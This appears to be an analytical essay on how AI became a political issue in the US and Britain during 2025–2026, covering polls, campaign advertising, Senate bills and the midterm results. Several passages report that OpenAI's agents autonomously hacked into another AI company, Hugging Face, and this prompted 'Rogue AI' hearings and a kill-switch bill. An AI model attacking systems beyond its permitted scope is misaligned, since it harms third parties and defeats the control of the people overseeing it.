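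An issue can matter even when its salience is low. In battleground states, AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism as a voting issue, even though under 1 percent of respondents chose it. Hashim and colleagues thought this remarkable for a subject that had influenced almost nobody's vote at the previous election. Polls that allow only one answer also miss people who care about AI because of another issue. For example, a voter worried about an electricity bill will probably answer "the economy", even though a data centre may have contributed to the worry.

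These figures make it doubtful that AI has reached the height of the second stage in Downs's scheme. Experts are alarmed and most of the public is concerned, but hardly anyone ranks the problem first. If AI has not reached that height, attention has not yet had a real peak, and the quiet of 2024 and early 2025 was a lull rather than the end of the cycle. The polls fit about equally well with the opposite interpretation, that attention peaked in 2023 and AI is now an old issue that occasionally revives.

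### Whether elites follow the public

All three models are mainly about the public and the political agenda, so they do not directly explain why a senator or a bishop became worried. Politicians may follow voters, lead them or ignore them.

Campaigns behaved in 2026 as if talking about AI could win votes. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its "redbox" messages for almost half of the key contested seats. Campaigns use these public notes to tell outside groups, which are not allowed to coordinate with candidates, what to emphasise. AI and technology was the sixth-largest subject of Democratic advertising by spending. Because advertising is expensive, this is better evidence of what campaigns believed than interviews are. Most of the AI and technology advertising concerned data centres and tax breaks, although one advertisement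 in Montana featured Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

The idea that politicians follow voters does not explain 2025 so easily. Pew found that general concern about AI was no higher that June than in 2023, yet state officials, senators and populist conservatives opposed the industry much more actively. They could have been reacting to concern that already existed, once the moratorium forced them to take a position. Before then, politicians could share the concern of half the country without having to act on it.

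Leaders can also influence what the public fears. In the discussion Mills reported on, Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that AI executives' warnings about jobs and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. This is plausible, but the public already distrusted social media companies, so it is hard to separate the two causes. The fall in Republican concern after 2023 may also be a case of voters following leaders.

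Politicians can ignore the public most easily on issues of low salience. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that elites and institutions determine policy on such issues more than popular opinion does. Wlezien also found that policymakers follow the public only partly. He reasoned that if they followed it closely, demand for more or less spending would settle quickly, but it drifted for years at a time. A president can therefore promote AI against the wishes of three-quarters of voters and lose few votes over it, as long as those voters care more about prices.

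Brad Carson, who runs Public First, a network of safety super PACs, thinks a small group can still be decisive. In a post that Hashim and colleagues quote, he described politics as a matter of "stitching together intense voters". Gun control and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet both have decided elections. But the people who vote on guns or abortion have organised for decades and usually know which party is on their side, while the voters who cared most about AI in 2026 had neither advantage.

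## Whether the concern of 2025 led to the political change of 2026

In August 2025 the race with China was the dominant AI concern in Congress, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). By September 2026, dozens of members wanted urgent action because AI researchers had warned that the technology might kill everyone. The critics of 2025 came before this change but did not necessarily cause it. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime, and an accident like that, or an ordinary election victory for the Democrats, might have changed the politics without the critics.

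### July to December 2026

*OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI expected such attacks "to become more commonplace". A day later, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

The wider reaction came seven weeks later, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had worked there for only four months and gave up his equity. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had given warnings before, but this one drew in legislators who rarely said much about AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's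 *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress.

Coxon's resignation publicized the Senate's talks on a safety bill but did not start them. Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium in 2025, said that week that he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported the next day that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. By 16 September a law before the midterms had become very unlikely, and Senator John Kennedy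 told Everett and Gold that one was also unlikely in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

Senators from both parties made separate inquiries about the attack, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). On 30 September Josh Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI", which Sam Altman declined to attend. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause ("if you break it, you pay for it") and that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

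President Trump took the opposite side, posting on 14 September that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. He found such requests suspicious, but they are also some evidence that the executives were sincere. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and classed it with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia.

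Trump soon sounded less hostile. In late September he received AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as effectively letting the companies police themselves. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". He wanted it to keep America ahead in AI and protect the interests of all Americans. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. Trump did not specify its powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

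In November, Trump accepted that AI carries some risk without accepting any particular rule. Early that month, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands. According to Mills, voters in the 41 local ballot contests on data centres approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The industry's one success was in Harwood,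 North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other large developments.

The Texas governor's race may matter more to the industry than any of those measures. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, won after campaigning to halt data-centre construction until the state passes a law on water, electricity, air and property rights. Texas accounts for 41 percent of the new American capacity expected in 2028, according to Curi's *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (2026).

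On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham also planned to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. In September his government had declined to support Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence, which addressed the same fear but was stricter than the proposed compact.

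### Three explanations

The critics of 2025 may have brought about the political change of 2026 by preparing coalitions and draft laws that were ready when the public began to pay attention. Or the incidents may have caused the change, and would have alarmed politicians even if the critics had said nothing in 2025. It is also possible that the Democrats won because of prices and an unpopular president, and brought their views on AI into office with them.

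These explanations can be partly true together, but they predict different evidence.

| Evidence | If the critics of 2025 mattered most | If the incidents mattered most | If the Democratic victory mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Serious bills before July | A jump soon after the attack | Little change before November |
| Sponsors | The people who wrote the bills of 2025 | Mostly newcomers | Democrats, including many with no record on AI |
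| Republicans | Some defy their party before July | Many join after July | Few join |
| Campaign advertising | The disputes of 2025 | Rogue AI | Mostly other subjects |

### Timing and sponsors

Lawmakers were already acting on AI before the attack. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had released their draft in early June, and Illinois had passed its frontier AI law in May. Some observers also expected political change even without a disaster. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, online by May 2026, predicted "a brief policy window" right after the midterms. McGuire argued before the attack that political pressure would keep building as long as Washington put off serious policy.

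The attack may have had less influence on the July bills than their dates suggest, because members of Congress can announce a bill within a day if they already know what they want to do. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the day after Rowe's report, but had adapted it from their June draft. The kill-switch bill is better evidence that the attack influenced legislation, because its sponsors presented it as a response. It was probably the bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, though, and Lieu had already sponsored the AI whistleblower bill in 2025.

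The wider reaction in September is harder to explain without the incidents. Coxon's post did not reveal a new danger, and AI researchers had been giving similar warnings since 2023. The obvious difference was that by September, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported that Hawley used the new warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry into the July attack. The warnings and the attack each made the other more persuasive. But if the attack had been enough by itself, the wider reaction would probably have come in July.

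The leading sponsors were mostly familiar. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier, Lieu promoted the kill switch, and Bernie Sanders had announced his proposed ban on superintelligence five days before Coxon's post. The main newcomers were Republicans, including Moran, Kennedy and Celeste Maloy, who signed on to the outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. This fits a combination of the first two explanations, in which experienced legislators supplied most of the texts and the incidents brought them some new allies.

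The texts also became stricter after the attack, and by December they no longer overrode stronger state laws. The campaigners of 2025 probably would not have achieved this without an incident. They had spent that year trying to protect state laws and had won only weak frontier rules in California and New York.

Burnham's proposal is evidence that the Democrats' victory does not explain everything, because British politicians did not need an American election to become worried. The campaign group ControlAI had been recruiting British parliamentarians since before the attack, so Britain does not show what effect incidents can have where nobody has campaigned beforehand. Burnham may also have chosen AI because it was a convenient subject for his G20 presidency.

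### Republican movement

Some Republicans broke with the administration before July. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, had proposed an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He kept talking about AI safety, attacked money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs", and still won his state Senate race in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). This is good evidence that he acted from conviction, since he risked his career, and that the concern of 2025 had continued into June. But Utah is one state, and voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

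After the attack, more Republicans spoke up, but few did much. Most members who called for action after Coxon's post were Democrats. With four working days left before the election recess, Solender found no sign that House Republican leaders considered the matter urgent. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow data-centre bill. In late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

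Cruz may have become more concerned about AI risk. The year after he fought for the moratorium, he talked about catastrophic risk on television. But he had wanted Congress to override the states all along, and a federal safety law could be a way to do that.

Trump made it riskier for Republicans to dissent in September when he blamed Democrats for the panic. Hawley still held his hearing two weeks later, and after the midterms Maloy became the only Republican to sponsor any of the three December bills, but they are exceptions. Without a Democratic majority, these bills would have little chance of a vote, which is the best argument that the election mattered.

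### What the campaigns talked about

*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. In several House districts, Democratic groups attacked Republican members for voting in 2025 against state AI laws. Curi reports that Democrats unseated Republicans in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania after campaigning on AI.

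The vote in question was presumably on 22 May 2025, when the House passed Trump's tax bill with the moratorium in it. Republican senators protected themselves politically by voting to delete the moratorium. House Republicans never got a separate vote on it, so they remained on record as supporting it. Seventeen months after the House vote, that support was helping their opponents, even though the moratorium never became law. This is the clearest direct connection between the disputes of 2025 and the election of 2026.

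Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that campaigned on AI, won all six races it spent money on, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*. This does not show that its advertisements won those seats, because Democrats were winning all over the country. If each of the six candidates had an 80 percent chance of winning without the advertisements, and the races were independent, all six would win about a quarter of the time.

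The two big networks of AI super PACs, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their advertisements largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). People who had studied the issue for years and could afford good polling evidently thought other subjects would move more votes.

Candidates did talk about rogue AI in the campaign, but usually as part of an argument about money and power. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley" for digging bunkers while warning that their own technology "risks human extinction". Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, and tied AI to jobs and the cost of living. Curi counts Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Matt Little of Minnesota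 among the safety advocates who won or were about to win House seats. Little's best-known AI proposal is a ban on new data centres, so Curi's label covers people with quite different aims.

The Democratic victory does not explain the results of the local ballot measures on data centres well. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on them. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, participants called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". When he pointed out that data centres run satellite navigation and Netflix, some answered that those were already working fine. This hostility was bipartisan, but it had almost nothing to do with fear of losing control of AI.

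Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, far above Buchanan's 1 percent. But voters could choose several factors, and more of them chose corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The Democrats would very likely have won even if AI had not been an issue.

They also won without agreeing on what to do about it. Irwin and colleagues describe progressives who want moratoriums and taxes to protect workers, business-friendly members who want milder versions of both, incrementalists who would start with disclosure and children's safety, and a group that has adopted the safety lobby's demands, such as independent audits of frontier models. "There is no plan," one party insider told them. The work of 2025 matters more as a result, because a majority without its own programme is more likely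 to use bills that somebody has already written. This gives Trahan, Lieu and the state legislators behind SB 53 more influence than they would have from their numbers alone.

The incidents therefore seem to have determined when Congress became alarmed and how strict the new bills were, while people who had worked on the subject since 2025 or earlier determined much of what the bills contained. The election gave those bills a chance of passing. The June draft makes it likely that Congress would have debated some federal frontier law in 2027 even without the attack, though probably a weaker one that overrode state laws.

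### The case that nothing has reversed

All of this concerns attention, bills and promises, and by early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI. Trump could veto any such bill until January 2029. If the Democrats gained seven Senate seats and lost none, they would have 54. They would need 60 votes to end debate on most bills and, if all senators voted, 67 to override a veto.

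*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that members who want heavy regulation will have to get it past a president who prefers a light touch. It presents this as an opportunity for modest rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The threat of a veto makes a strict law less likely, but a majority in Congress can bargain by attaching AI rules to defence or spending bills that Trump needs. Republicans failed to do this with the moratorium in late 2025, though they were trying to take away powers that states wanted to keep.

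The industry's allies think the alarm was artificial. David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested in September that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election and competition from open-source AI, according to Basu. A year earlier, Sacks had blamed donors for public distrust. Coordination might explain a burst of posts on X, but the attack did happen, and OpenAI acknowledged it. The backlash also included two Republicans, Hawley and Luna, which would be strange for an operation meant to help the Democrats.

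Buchanan's figures suggest, more modestly, that politicians may be reading a mandate into an election about other things. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, partly agreed. In the discussion Mills reported on, he said voters felt that the world was moving faster and escaping their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. He also warned against turning local opposition to data centres into a national ban, because some places want the investment. Voters with this general unease might support a law on frontier models, but they might equally be satisfied by cheaper electricity.

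The anger also had limits. On the same day, Californians appeared to reject a 5 percent wealth tax on billionaires. The state's technology leaders had spent heavily to defeat it, and Gavin Newsom and other prominent Democrats had opposed it.

Investors' reactions were mixed. Technology shares fell after the midterms because investors feared that companies would build data centres more slowly, and Curi reports that nearly two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2028 could face delays. But most of the American data centres due in 2027 were already under construction, and few analysts expected Democrats to block building permanently. The Next Web reported in October that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on AI infrastructure. Two weeks after the election, Anthropic completed the largest share sale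 on record.

People who expected strict limits on frontier AI would hardly have paid so much for those shares. The buyers could be wrong, or they might expect limits that would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. The Manchester Compact gives them little reason to worry yet, because it only proposes principles and would need the support of a president who had rejected robust regulation eleven days before Burnham announced it.
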